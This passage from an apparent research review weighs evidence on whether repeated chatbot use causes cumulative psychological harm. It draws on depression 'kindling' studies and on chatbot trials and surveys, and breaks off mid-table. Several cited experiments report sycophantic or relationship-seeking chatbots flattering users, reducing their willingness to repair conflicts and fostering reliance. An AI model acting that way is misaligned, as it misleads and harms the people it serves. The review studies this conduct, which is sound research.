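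For bipolar disorder, the evidence is weaker. *The stress sensitization hypothesis* found no effect of past episodes on the response to stress, but it followed only 58 adults for a year. *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* found that stressful events raised the risk of both first and later hospital admissions, even when it excluded events related to the illness. If episodes became independent of stress, the effect should have been weaker for later admissions.

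Later episodes also do not necessarily get worse. *Suicidal ideation across depressive episodes* followed people with depression for nine years and compared their symptoms during recurrences with those at the start. Most symptoms were no more severe, and several were milder. Suicidal thoughts were less severe in recurrences at the two-year follow-up and did not differ clearly from the starting level at four years. People may have joined the study when they were unusually ill, which would make later episodes look mild by comparison. These results do not show whether each episode makes another more likely.

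### Can people start out "kindled"?

In a sequel, *Genetic Risk, Number of Previous Depressive Episodes, and Stressful Life Events* (2001), Kendler, Thornton and Gardner considered two main roles for inherited risk. Genes might speed up kindling, so that high-risk people lose the link between stressful events and depression after fewer episodes. Or high-risk people might be *prekindled*, able to become depressed with little provocation from the beginning.

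They estimated each woman's genetic risk from her twin's history of depression. Risk was highest for women whose identical twin had been depressed, lowest for those whose identical twin had not, and in between for women with non-identical twins, who share fewer genes.

| Genetic risk | Twin | Weakening of the link between events and depression, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Identical, never depressed | 23% |
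| Low | Non-identical, never depressed | About 12% |
| High | Non-identical, has been depressed | About 12% |
| Highest | Identical, has been depressed | 8% (not statistically significant) |

The link between stressful events and depressive episodes changed least in the women at highest genetic risk, because it was already weak before their first episode. If genes sped up kindling, these women would have the largest figure in the table. A stressful event accompanied 59.7% of first episodes in the lowest-risk group but only 38.2% in the highest. A high-risk woman who had never been depressed responded to events much like a low-risk woman with three past episodes.

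A person can reach the same state through repeated illness or through inheritance, and a researcher who meets them only once cannot tell which. The same would apply to a chatbot user who became delusional after one flattering conversation, since that user might have been vulnerable all along, without any harm accumulating across sessions.

### Slater's fallacy

The oldest objection to kindling is that selection alone can make the average risk rise from one episode to the next, and overlooking this is known as *Slater's fallacy*.

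In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have all had one episode of depression. Each person in the first group always has a 30% chance of another episode, while each person in the second always has an 80% chance.

| Stage | People from the 30% group | People from the 80% group | Average chance of another episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% |
| After the second | 300 | 800 | 66% |
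| After the third | 90 | 640 | 74% |

After the first episode, 300 people from the low-risk group and 800 from the high-risk group become ill again, which is 55% of the 2,000. Only these 1,100 people can have a third episode, and nearly three-quarters of them are from the high-risk group. Among those who do have a third episode, 88% are from the high-risk group. A doctor who saw only the averages might conclude that each episode had made the next more likely.

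The intervals between episodes can appear to shorten in the same way. Suppose people in the low-risk group who become ill again do so after six years, and those in the high-risk group after two. The average interval falls from 3.1 years after the first episode to 2.5 after the second and 2.2 after the third, although no individual's intervals have changed. Studies of limited length exaggerate this apparent shortening, because a late interval has to be short to end before the study does.

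More detailed models of fixed vulnerability could also produce a steep rise in the risk of another episode as past episodes increase. *Major depression epidemiology from a diathesis-stress conceptualization* simulated ten years of depression as the product of vulnerability and stress. The number of episodes a simulated person had in the first nine years strongly predicted whether they had one in the tenth.

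*Questioning Kindling*, by Anderson, Monroe, Rohde and Lewinsohn, tested whether the fallacy explained the shortening intervals in real data on depression. Once the researchers corrected for it, the intervals no longer shortened. People who went on to have many episodes had short intervals between them from the start. The paper reports that the same correction had already removed the effect in research on bipolar disorder.

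### What happens when researchers allow for lasting differences?

A *frailty model* estimates the effect of past episodes while allowing each person to have a different underlying risk, called their frailty. In a simple version, the hazard of another episode after *k* earlier ones is

*z* × *h* × *g*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *h* is the hazard for an average person with no earlier episodes, *z* is the individual's frailty, which never changes, and *g* is the effect of each earlier episode. If *g* is 1, past episodes make no difference. If it is 1.2, each one raises the hazard by 20%. In the example of the two groups, a good frailty model should find two levels of *z* and a *g* of 1.

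The model can separate *z* from *g* because many people contribute more than one interval. Someone who relapses three times at one-year intervals probably has a high frailty. Someone whose intervals shrink from six years to three to one seems more likely to have been changed by the episodes. Researchers can't observe frailty directly, so they have to assume how it varies across the population, and a poor assumption can distort the estimate of *g*.

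*Recurrence in affective disorder* (Kessing, Olsen and Andersen, 1999) applied frailty models to all 20,350 patients in Denmark who had a first hospital admission for depression or bipolar disorder between 1971 and 1993. Past episodes still affected the rate of recurrence in women with depression and in both sexes with bipolar disorder. *The predictive effect of episodes on the risk of recurrence* (Kessing, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) applied the same kind of model to patients followed for much of their lives, and again found an effect in depression. Kessing and Andersen urged other researchers to reanalyse their long-term studies with frailty models in a letter, *Recurrence of Affective Disorder*.

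These results seem to contradict *Questioning Kindling*. One possible reason is that the Danish register recorded hospital admissions, not episodes. After one admission, a patient's family may recognise the signs sooner and doctors may be quicker to readmit the patient. Admissions would then become more frequent even if episodes did not. The two approaches also correct for differences between patients in different ways. But the Danish findings mean that Slater's fallacy cannot be assumed to explain the whole pattern.

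In four systematic reviews, Buckman and colleagues found that a history of recurrence strongly predicts further depression. But when they set the minimum size for included studies, they allowed for the possibility that any effect of multiple previous episodes might be small.

In one of the newest studies, Ćavar Mišković and colleagues surveyed students in Zagreb three times, six months apart, and separated each student's usual level of stress and emotional problems from temporary changes. Students who were generally more stressed also had more emotional problems, but a rise in a student's stress did not predict a rise in those problems six months later. This counts against slow effects of stress on ordinary teenagers. It is a weaker test of kindling, because the researchers did not examine whether students reacted more strongly to later stress than to earlier stress. A reaction that lasted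 a few weeks could also have ended between surveys.

### Stress generation and poor memory

Illness can also produce the events that seem to trigger it. Researchers who study stress generation distinguish *dependent* events, which a person's own behaviour helps cause, from *independent* ones. *The Scars of Childhood Adversity* (Kok, van Rijsbergen and colleagues, 2014) gives a conflict with a colleague as an example of the first and a long wait for an appointment as an example of the second.

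People with more past episodes report more stress. In the Virginia study, they had more stressful events and more severe ones. In Gan and Gibb's study, women with recurrent depression averaged 0.88 events of each type per six months, compared with 0.57 for women who had never been depressed. The women with recurrent depression may have helped cause some of the events, or they may have had harder lives.

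Stress generation does not fully explain depressive symptoms. Kok and colleagues followed 138 patients who had recovered from recurrent depression and expected only dependent stress to predict their symptoms three months later, but the intensity of both dependent and independent stress did. They also found no sign that childhood adversity had made the patients more sensitive to daily stress. However, the patients rated the intensity themselves, and the researchers did not adjust for symptoms at the start, so people who already felt low may have rated the same hassles as more intense.

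Twin studies also help show how much of the link between stressful events and depression is causal. In *Causal Relationship Between Stressful Life Events and the Onset of Major Depression*, the odds of becoming depressed were 5.64 times as high in a month with a stressful event as in a month without one. When the researchers compared identical twins with each other, which holds genes and family background constant, the odds were 3.58 times as high. They concluded that about a third of the association was not causal, because the people most likely to have such events were also more likely to become depressed for other reasons.

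Poor memory is another problem, especially in studies that ask people about episodes long ago. A woman of 50 may remember that her divorce came before her first depression at 25, but forget the quarrel that came before her second. If she still remembers a quarrel from last month, her account would suggest that small events had begun to matter only recently. Kendler and colleagues limited this problem by asking about the past year, but they acknowledge that memory may still have biased the results. For example, a depressed person may look for a past event to explain the depression and find one.

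### The same problem with heavy chatbot users

Suppose a survey finds that people who have used a chatbot for a year have more mental health crises per month than new users. Either sensitization or selection could explain this.

In an invented example, 10,000 people start using a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's mental health. Of these, 1,000 are vulnerable and have a 5% chance of a crisis each month, and the other 9,000 have a 0.1% chance. The average chance in the first month is 0.59%.

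If a tenth of the less vulnerable users lose interest each month and all the vulnerable ones stay, the average after a year is 1.5%, which looks like sensitization. If only people who have had a crisis leave, the average falls to 0.38%, which looks like habituation. Nobody's risk has changed in either case, so the company could get opposite answers about the same harmless chatbot depending on who stops using it.

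Distress could also drive use (*reverse causation*). A man who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night and spend the rest of it typing to a chatbot, so his use would rise sharply before anyone recognised that he was ill. Even a study that recorded his chatbot use in March and his crisis in April would have the order wrong, because the illness began before the increase in use.

Kendler and colleagues faced a similar question whenever an event and a depression began in the same month. They assumed the event came first, and checked this against what the women said had brought on the depression. Among those who gave enough detail, about 85% named the event. Chatbot researchers could ask users the same question, but a person with a delusion may not agree that anything is wrong, let alone say when it started.

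These explanations can all be true of one person. Loneliness might lead someone to a chatbot, heavy use might leave less time for friends, and the resulting isolation might make the next disappointment harder to bear. Researchers would need to estimate how much each step contributed, and they cannot do that by comparing heavy and light users.

### What is firm enough to guide a test?

The best-supported finding for test design is that people with a history of episodes are at higher risk. Testers can act on this without settling whether scarring explains it. They can give simulated users different histories, such as no earlier episode, one or several, and check whether the chatbot adapts when a user mentions an earlier episode. The twin studies suggest that the first few episodes matter most. In the women at lowest genetic risk, almost all of the change came by the third episode, so comparing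 no episodes with three is likely to be more useful than comparing ten with fifteen.

Prekindling gives testers a reason to include vulnerable people who have no history. If testers reserved the most fragile users for late sessions, they would miss anyone who was in danger from the first session, and they could not separate the effect of vulnerability from the effect of time.

There is reasonable evidence that people with recurrent depression react to minor stress, but nobody has shown conclusively that their past episodes caused this sensitivity. Tests should therefore include both dramatic triggers and small ones, such as a dismissive reply or a little too much agreement.

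The claim that episodes come at ever shorter intervals is much less secure, because it depends heavily on how researchers correct for individual differences. Autonomy is also doubtful, since events still seem to matter after many episodes. Testers should not program either pattern into a simulated user and then treat the resulting crises as evidence that chatbots cause them, because a simulated user whose threshold falls after every session will eventually break down by design.

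Most of this research concerns depression over years in people who had already been ill. It gives little support to the idea that ordinary chatbot sessions could sensitize someone who has never had an episode. That idea is still worth testing, but testers should take just as seriously the possibility that risk differs between people and stays constant for each person.

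## What do experiments show about one session compared with weeks of use?

When researchers randomly assign people to use a particular chatbot or to give chatbots up, the groups should differ only by chance at the start. This lets researchers separate the chatbot's effect from selection, which they can't do by comparing heavy and light users. These experiments have lasted from a few minutes to about a month. Some effects fade with repetition and others last or grow, but none of the experiments clearly shows sensitization.

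### What can one conversation do?

One conversation can change how people see a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some used a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the rest used a non-sycophantic version. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

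In another experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and one reply to it, either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic reply made them two points more likely to think the user was right. Part of that gap may come from the non-sycophantic reply, because the researchers chose disputes in which most people blamed the user, and that reply blamed the user too. The experiment compares approval with criticism, so it cannot show how much each one changed people's minds. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict.

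Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that set out several points of view without taking sides, and found smaller differences. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then predicted how discussing it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations, SD) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (by 0.26 SD). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

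In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. The researchers worry that the same process could feed delusions, although confidence about a puzzle is very different from a delusion.

These effects do not require previous use of the chatbot, so they are not evidence of cumulative harm. The ratings were also collected soon after the conversation, so they do not show how long the change lasts.

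### How did Kirk and colleagues vary the dose?

Kirk and colleagues, whose month-long trial also tested memory, varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the pattern to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made it joke, claim feelings and personal experiences, and express interest in getting to know the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five settings, from −1 (the most distant) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

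The researchers steered the model because users can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly, though an instruction would have been simpler. When they simulated users who asked for a different style, the steered model barely changed. In a check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting rose, and its replies remained coherent. Its sycophancy also rose, from 37% to 89% on one test across a slightly wider range of settings, so some reactions to the warmer versions may be reactions to flattery.

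The main trial began with 2,028 adults representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, with the same setting each time. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and filled in a follow-up survey about a month later.

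Researchers randomly assigned participants within each trial, so differences between warm and distant chatbots are good evidence of cause and effect. But they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of use. The single-session and month-long groups came from the same pool of volunteers but may still have differed in ways that affected the results.

### Which effects fade?

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by about 3 points (0.17 per session) and ratings of the distant ones rose by nearly 4 (0.19 per session), so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings of the distant chatbots.

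The 3-point loss is consistent with habituation, because the chatbot's setting stayed the same. Relationship-seeking chatbots also improved people's mood at first, but that benefit shrank over the month. People rated warm and distant chatbots as similarly helpful throughout, so they had not lost all interest in the warmer ones.

People found moderately relationship-seeking chatbots the most engaging and became most attached to them, while the strongest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 on their scale, not far below the most appealing setting of 0.5. They also point out that developers often train models on ratings from single conversations, and these ratings would overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

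Other effects neither fade nor build up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. The conversations continued to relieve loneliness, but the relief did not accumulate across sessions.

### Does anything grow with repetition?

Every Friday, participants in the month-long trial rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a measure Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots than with distant ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

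The rise in sadness is consistent with sensitization, but most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. On the first three Fridays, they knew they would talk to it again on Monday. The greater loss on the fourth Friday could explain the greater sadness even if people had not become more sensitive.

Kirk and colleagues also classed individual participants as showing signs of dependency if their liking for the chatbot fell over the month while their separation distress rose. This pattern resembles the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, in which "wanting" grows without liking. It appeared in 23% of participants. There was one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics instead of a distant chatbot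 and political topics.

One in 11 is a large effect if the profile measures dependency, but it is uncertain whether it does. A person fits the profile if their liking falls and their distress rises, even slightly, so the result does not mean that one person in 11 developed an addiction. We should also expect more people to fit the profile in the relationship-seeking group, because average liking fell there and rose in the distant group, while distress rose in both. The result may therefore largely restate these average trends.

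Reliance on the chatbot is more likely to be a cumulative effect. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher than those assigned to political ones, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9. The last week's goodbye could have added to the wish for more conversations, but it less easily explains why people became more comfortable sharing.

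Ibrahim and colleagues found another possible case in a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Participants either talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions, so they could not have become more understanding by learning about the user. The change must have come from the users, who may have grown more sensitive to sympathy, learned to explain themselves better or chosen more personal subjects.

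Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend on a similar measure. Participants in their trial felt less understood and connected each week, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Both results may be right, since the trials used different chatbots and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing policy. But together they do not support a general rule that people respond more strongly to a chatbot's sympathy the longer they use it.

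Some effects appeared early and then changed little. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early in the three weeks and persisted. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with relationship-seeking chatbots saw them as more like a friend and less like a tool by the end of the first week, with no clear change after that. A week-long test could have detected either effect.

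### What appears after a month but not after one session?

The table shows the effect of relationship-seeking chatbots, compared with distant ones, in Kirk and colleagues' two trials. The first two rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | After one session | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +1.3 (could be chance) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +0.9 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
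| Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot | No effect of dose detected | Most common at a moderate dose |
| Emotional and social health | No effect detected | No effect detected |

The first two results suggest that repeated use matters, but the trials also differed in when people answered these questions. People in the month-long trial answered at the end of their last session, while people in the other trial answered about a month after their only conversation. One session might have had an effect that wore off before anyone measured it.

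The goodbye test avoids this problem because it came at the end of the session in both trials. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and finishing at once. Participants received a fixed payment, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after one session, which implies that about 28% chose to after one session. Still, people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more willing to spend a few extra minutes on a goodbye.

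Even if the month of use caused all of these differences, they would not show sensitization. If each session added the same amount to a person's intention to seek AI companionship, an effect of 5.8 points after 20 sessions would mean about 0.3 points per session, which is far too small for the single-session trial to detect. An effect would then appear after a month but not after one session, even though later sessions had no more effect than earlier ones.

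A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning people to one session or twenty, then giving both groups a break from the AI followed by the same further session. Neither of Kirk and colleagues' trials did this.

### Do weeks of use affect wellbeing?

On average, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined questions on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD. The trial ruled out all but a very small average effect of warmth, but not an effect of chatbots in general, because every participant used one.

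At the end of the month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional group was doing about as well as the single-session group, and the political group was doing better. Emotional conversations may therefore have brought less benefit without doing harm, but this interpretation depends on the comparison between trials, which was not randomized.

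*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

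People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The MIT Media Lab, which ran the trial with OpenAI, says the design cannot establish whether longer use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, and lonelier people may have talked more. Follow-up surveys without random assignment, such as *Living with AI Companions*, have the same limitation.

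In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire for company after one week and two weeks, but not after three.

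Replika also wasn't especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. But participants had not sought out a companion, so this is weak evidence about people who download one because they want it.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With about 78 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' larger trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were 0.20 SD less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7, but they did not spend less time with others. Guingrich and Graziano's trial would probably have missed a difference in satisfaction of that size.

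Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as an exploratory outcome, so the decline needs confirmation. The averages also do not show whether satisfaction fell week by week, which would be a cumulative effect, or dropped at the start and stayed low, which one or two conversations could have caused.

### What happens when people stop?

A trial that takes chatbots away can study people who have already used them for months or years. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for lapses.

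Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that stopped for longer. That group also saw more people in person, and the difference in daily social contact widened as the trial went on. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

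This experiment is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can make people slightly lonelier, but several things could have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better without AI. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depended heavily on a chatbot might have refused. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for dropouts, but the remaining groups may still have differed in ways the correction missed.

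Two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. This is larger than the earlier figure, but it comes from fewer people and a different calculation, so it does not show that the benefit had grown. People in this group also reported using AI less than the others did. ChatGPT records from those who shared them showed no significant difference, but the estimates were imprecise. The benefit may have lasted because people continued to use AI less, or because they had got back into the habit of calling their friends.

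The two weeks without AI served as a washout period, and the return to it was a kind of rechallenge. The follow-up showed no sign of the quick or strong return of loneliness that sensitization would predict. This is only weak evidence against sensitization, because people chose how much to use AI after the trial and nobody measured their reactions to a standard session.

One other finding does suggest a cumulative effect. Relative to the comparison group, people with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped using it than people with newer accounts did. Their usual daily time on it made no difference. Long use may gradually replace the habit of asking other people for help. But the researchers could not assign when people opened their accounts, and early adopters may have differed from later ones from the start.

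### What can these trials miss?

"Weeks of use" in these experiments means short, regular conversations. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for 100 to 200 minutes over the whole month. Someone experiencing a delusion might spend longer than that with a chatbot in one night. The trials are therefore better evidence of the effect of many separate sessions than of the effect of very heavy use.

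Mitchell and colleagues add that people in such trials have to talk to a chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers are recording them, so they may behave differently from people who use one for their own reasons. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer. The people most at risk of severe harm may be the least likely to complete a month of surveys.

Guingrich and Graziano checked whether vulnerable people reported larger social effects. They grouped the Replika users by mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures, and found no significant difference. But only 31 people were in the more vulnerable group. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one in 50 such people, a group that size would have about an even chance of containing no cases.

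A trial of 2,000 people is small for studying rare harm. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but used it only to report technical problems. If that means no serious harm occurred among the 1,996 people who started the month of conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. A group of this size would include only one or two people with psychosis or mania at the rate OpenAI estimated for its weekly users. An average effect of zero on wellbeing would hardly change if one of them became seriously ill.

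## What do follow-up surveys and chat records show?

Follow-up surveys and records of real conversations cover longer and heavier use than the experiments do. But the researchers don't control who uses a chatbot or how much, so selection and reverse causation are harder to rule out.

### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how freely they shared personal matters with it. Six more questions measured well-being, including life satisfaction, mood and loneliness.

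People's habits tended to last. Someone whose use was one SD more intense than average in the first survey was about 0.43 SD above average a year later, after adjustment for other differences. More intense early use also predicted more companionship use (0.32 SD) and more sharing (0.28 SD). But 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the app.

The links with well-being were much weaker. The table gives the main results for intensity as the change, in standard deviations (SD), that goes with a one-SD difference.

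| Link | Size |
|---|---|
| Early intensity and well-being a year later | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Intensity at follow-up and well-being at follow-up | −0.08 |
| Intensity at follow-up and time with people in person | −0.17 |
| Time with people in person and well-being at follow-up | +0.14 |
| Early well-being and well-being a year later | +0.75 |

The researchers propose that heavy use leaves less time for other people, and that seeing less of them lowers well-being. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives an effect of only about −0.02 SD. The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the association between use and well-being. When they added in-person time to the model, the link between intensity and well-being shrank only from −0.08 to −0.06, though it was no longer statistically significant. Among the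 331 people who still used the app, it was −0.11 and remained significant.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with current use and well-being. Someone who becomes depressed may see friends less and open the app more, which would produce the same three links. In one check, the researchers estimated people's use at points between the surveys by blending the two measurements. The more weight they gave the earlier measurement, the weaker the link with well-being. This would happen if low mood drove current use, or if the effect of use soon wore off.

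People who had joined the app earlier did not fare worse at follow-up. The link between length of past use and well-being was 0.02 SD and could be chance. This is evidence against harm that builds up steadily with time on the app, but about half of the original participants had already used it for more than a year, and people it had harmed may have left before the study began.

### What does a 37% return rate do to the results?

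Only 37% of the original participants completed the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. About nine in ten of those who were still active took part.

Even so, the follow-up included too few of the heaviest users and too many people who had been less happy from the start. The odds of returning fell by 37% for each standard deviation (SD) of higher intensity in the first survey and by 27% for each SD of higher well-being.

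A simple before-and-after comparison is misleading because less happy people were more likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the original 1,182 people and 4.41 among the 439 who returned, but the average could have fallen even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

The researchers used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction is less reliable when people leave for reasons the first survey did not capture. For example, a user might become psychotic six months into the study and stop using both the app and the survey website.

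Losing such people matters more for rare harms than for average well-being. Even if none of the 439 had suffered a severe crisis, the 3/*N* rule would allow a rate of up to 0.7% among people like them. The rule would set no limit on the rate among the 743 who did not return.

### Which users develop problems?

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. Participants completed surveys in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. The last survey included ten questions to measure *problematic use*, which is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

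The August 2024 survey had asked why people used AI. All four motives predicted a higher problematic-use score a year later, on a scale from 1 to 5. A motive one standard deviation stronger than average was associated with a score 0.33 points higher for companionship, 0.31 for escape from problems, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical help. The study was too small to show that any motive was a stronger predictor than the others.

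Serious problems were rare. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so some people may already have had problems when they described their motives. The results may help identify people at risk, but they do not show that anyone's use became more problematic over the year.

What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between seeking company and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. Suh and colleagues conclude that developers should watch for a drift towards emotional use. But they asked about emotional use only in the last survey, so they did not observe whether it changed over time. The questions about emotional use and problematic use may also overlap, because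 the questionnaire they adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use.

The original experiment had assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, they did not differ significantly from the other participants in problematic use, dependence on AI, loneliness or social connection. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

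### Does distress lead to heavier use?

In the same study, neither loneliness nor a mental health condition in June 2024 clearly predicted problematic use 14 months later. The correlations were 0.03 and 0.11, and in a group of this size anything below about 0.19 could be chance. When Suh and colleagues measured both loneliness and problematic use in August 2025, the two had a correlation of 0.29, but either could have led to the other.

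The participants' mental health also got worse over the study. At follow-up, twenty-five people reported a condition they had not reported at the start, and only two no longer reported one. However, reporting a condition at follow-up was not associated with how much people used AI or how problematic their use was.

A *cross-lagged panel* study measures distress and use in every survey, so it can test both directions. Researchers check whether distress predicts later use among people with similar earlier use, and whether use predicts later distress among people with similar earlier distress. Huang and colleagues published such a study of adolescents in 2024. Suh and colleagues cite it as evidence that social and escape motives may be especially relevant to dependence on AI. This finding fits a path from distress to use, because someone who uses AI to escape stress is already under stress.

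Other research suggests that the influence may run both ways. Suh and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues found that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could cut them off further from people offline. Such a loop would be cumulative harm without sensitization. It would also make selection hard to separate from harm, because the loneliness that led someone to the chatbot in March could partly result from using it in January.

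### Can routine use become emotional dependence?

People may come to depend on a chatbot without looking for a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and starts to vent about a colleague. If the reply is comforting, the worker may go back to the chatbot the next time something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence*, because each choice makes the same choice more likely later.

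Their article argues mainly from Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT and does not report a new follow-up study. At the beginning and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or with AI.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for a person | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
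| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Random assignment makes these differences better evidence than the survey results. But the differences were in preferences, and the conversation topic had no significant effect on how much time participants spent with other people. The experiment also did not test whether people end up in emotional conversations without intending to, because one group was instructed to have them.

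Shi and colleagues measured the preference only twice, so they cannot show whether it grew with each session, as path dependence predicts, or changed once and then stayed the same.

*Living with AI Companions* offers some evidence of a gradual shift. Among the 331 people who kept using Character.AI, the number who described their relationship with its chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. But these people had chosen an app built around characters, so they are not a good guide to how people who use a chatbot for email are affected.

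### What do chat records add?

People may forget how they used a chatbot or be embarrassed to say, but chat records preserve what they wrote. Three studies have used such records on a large scale. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic researchers led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations that people who reported harm, or their families, chose to share.

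| Study | Sample | What the researchers coded | Did they follow the same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
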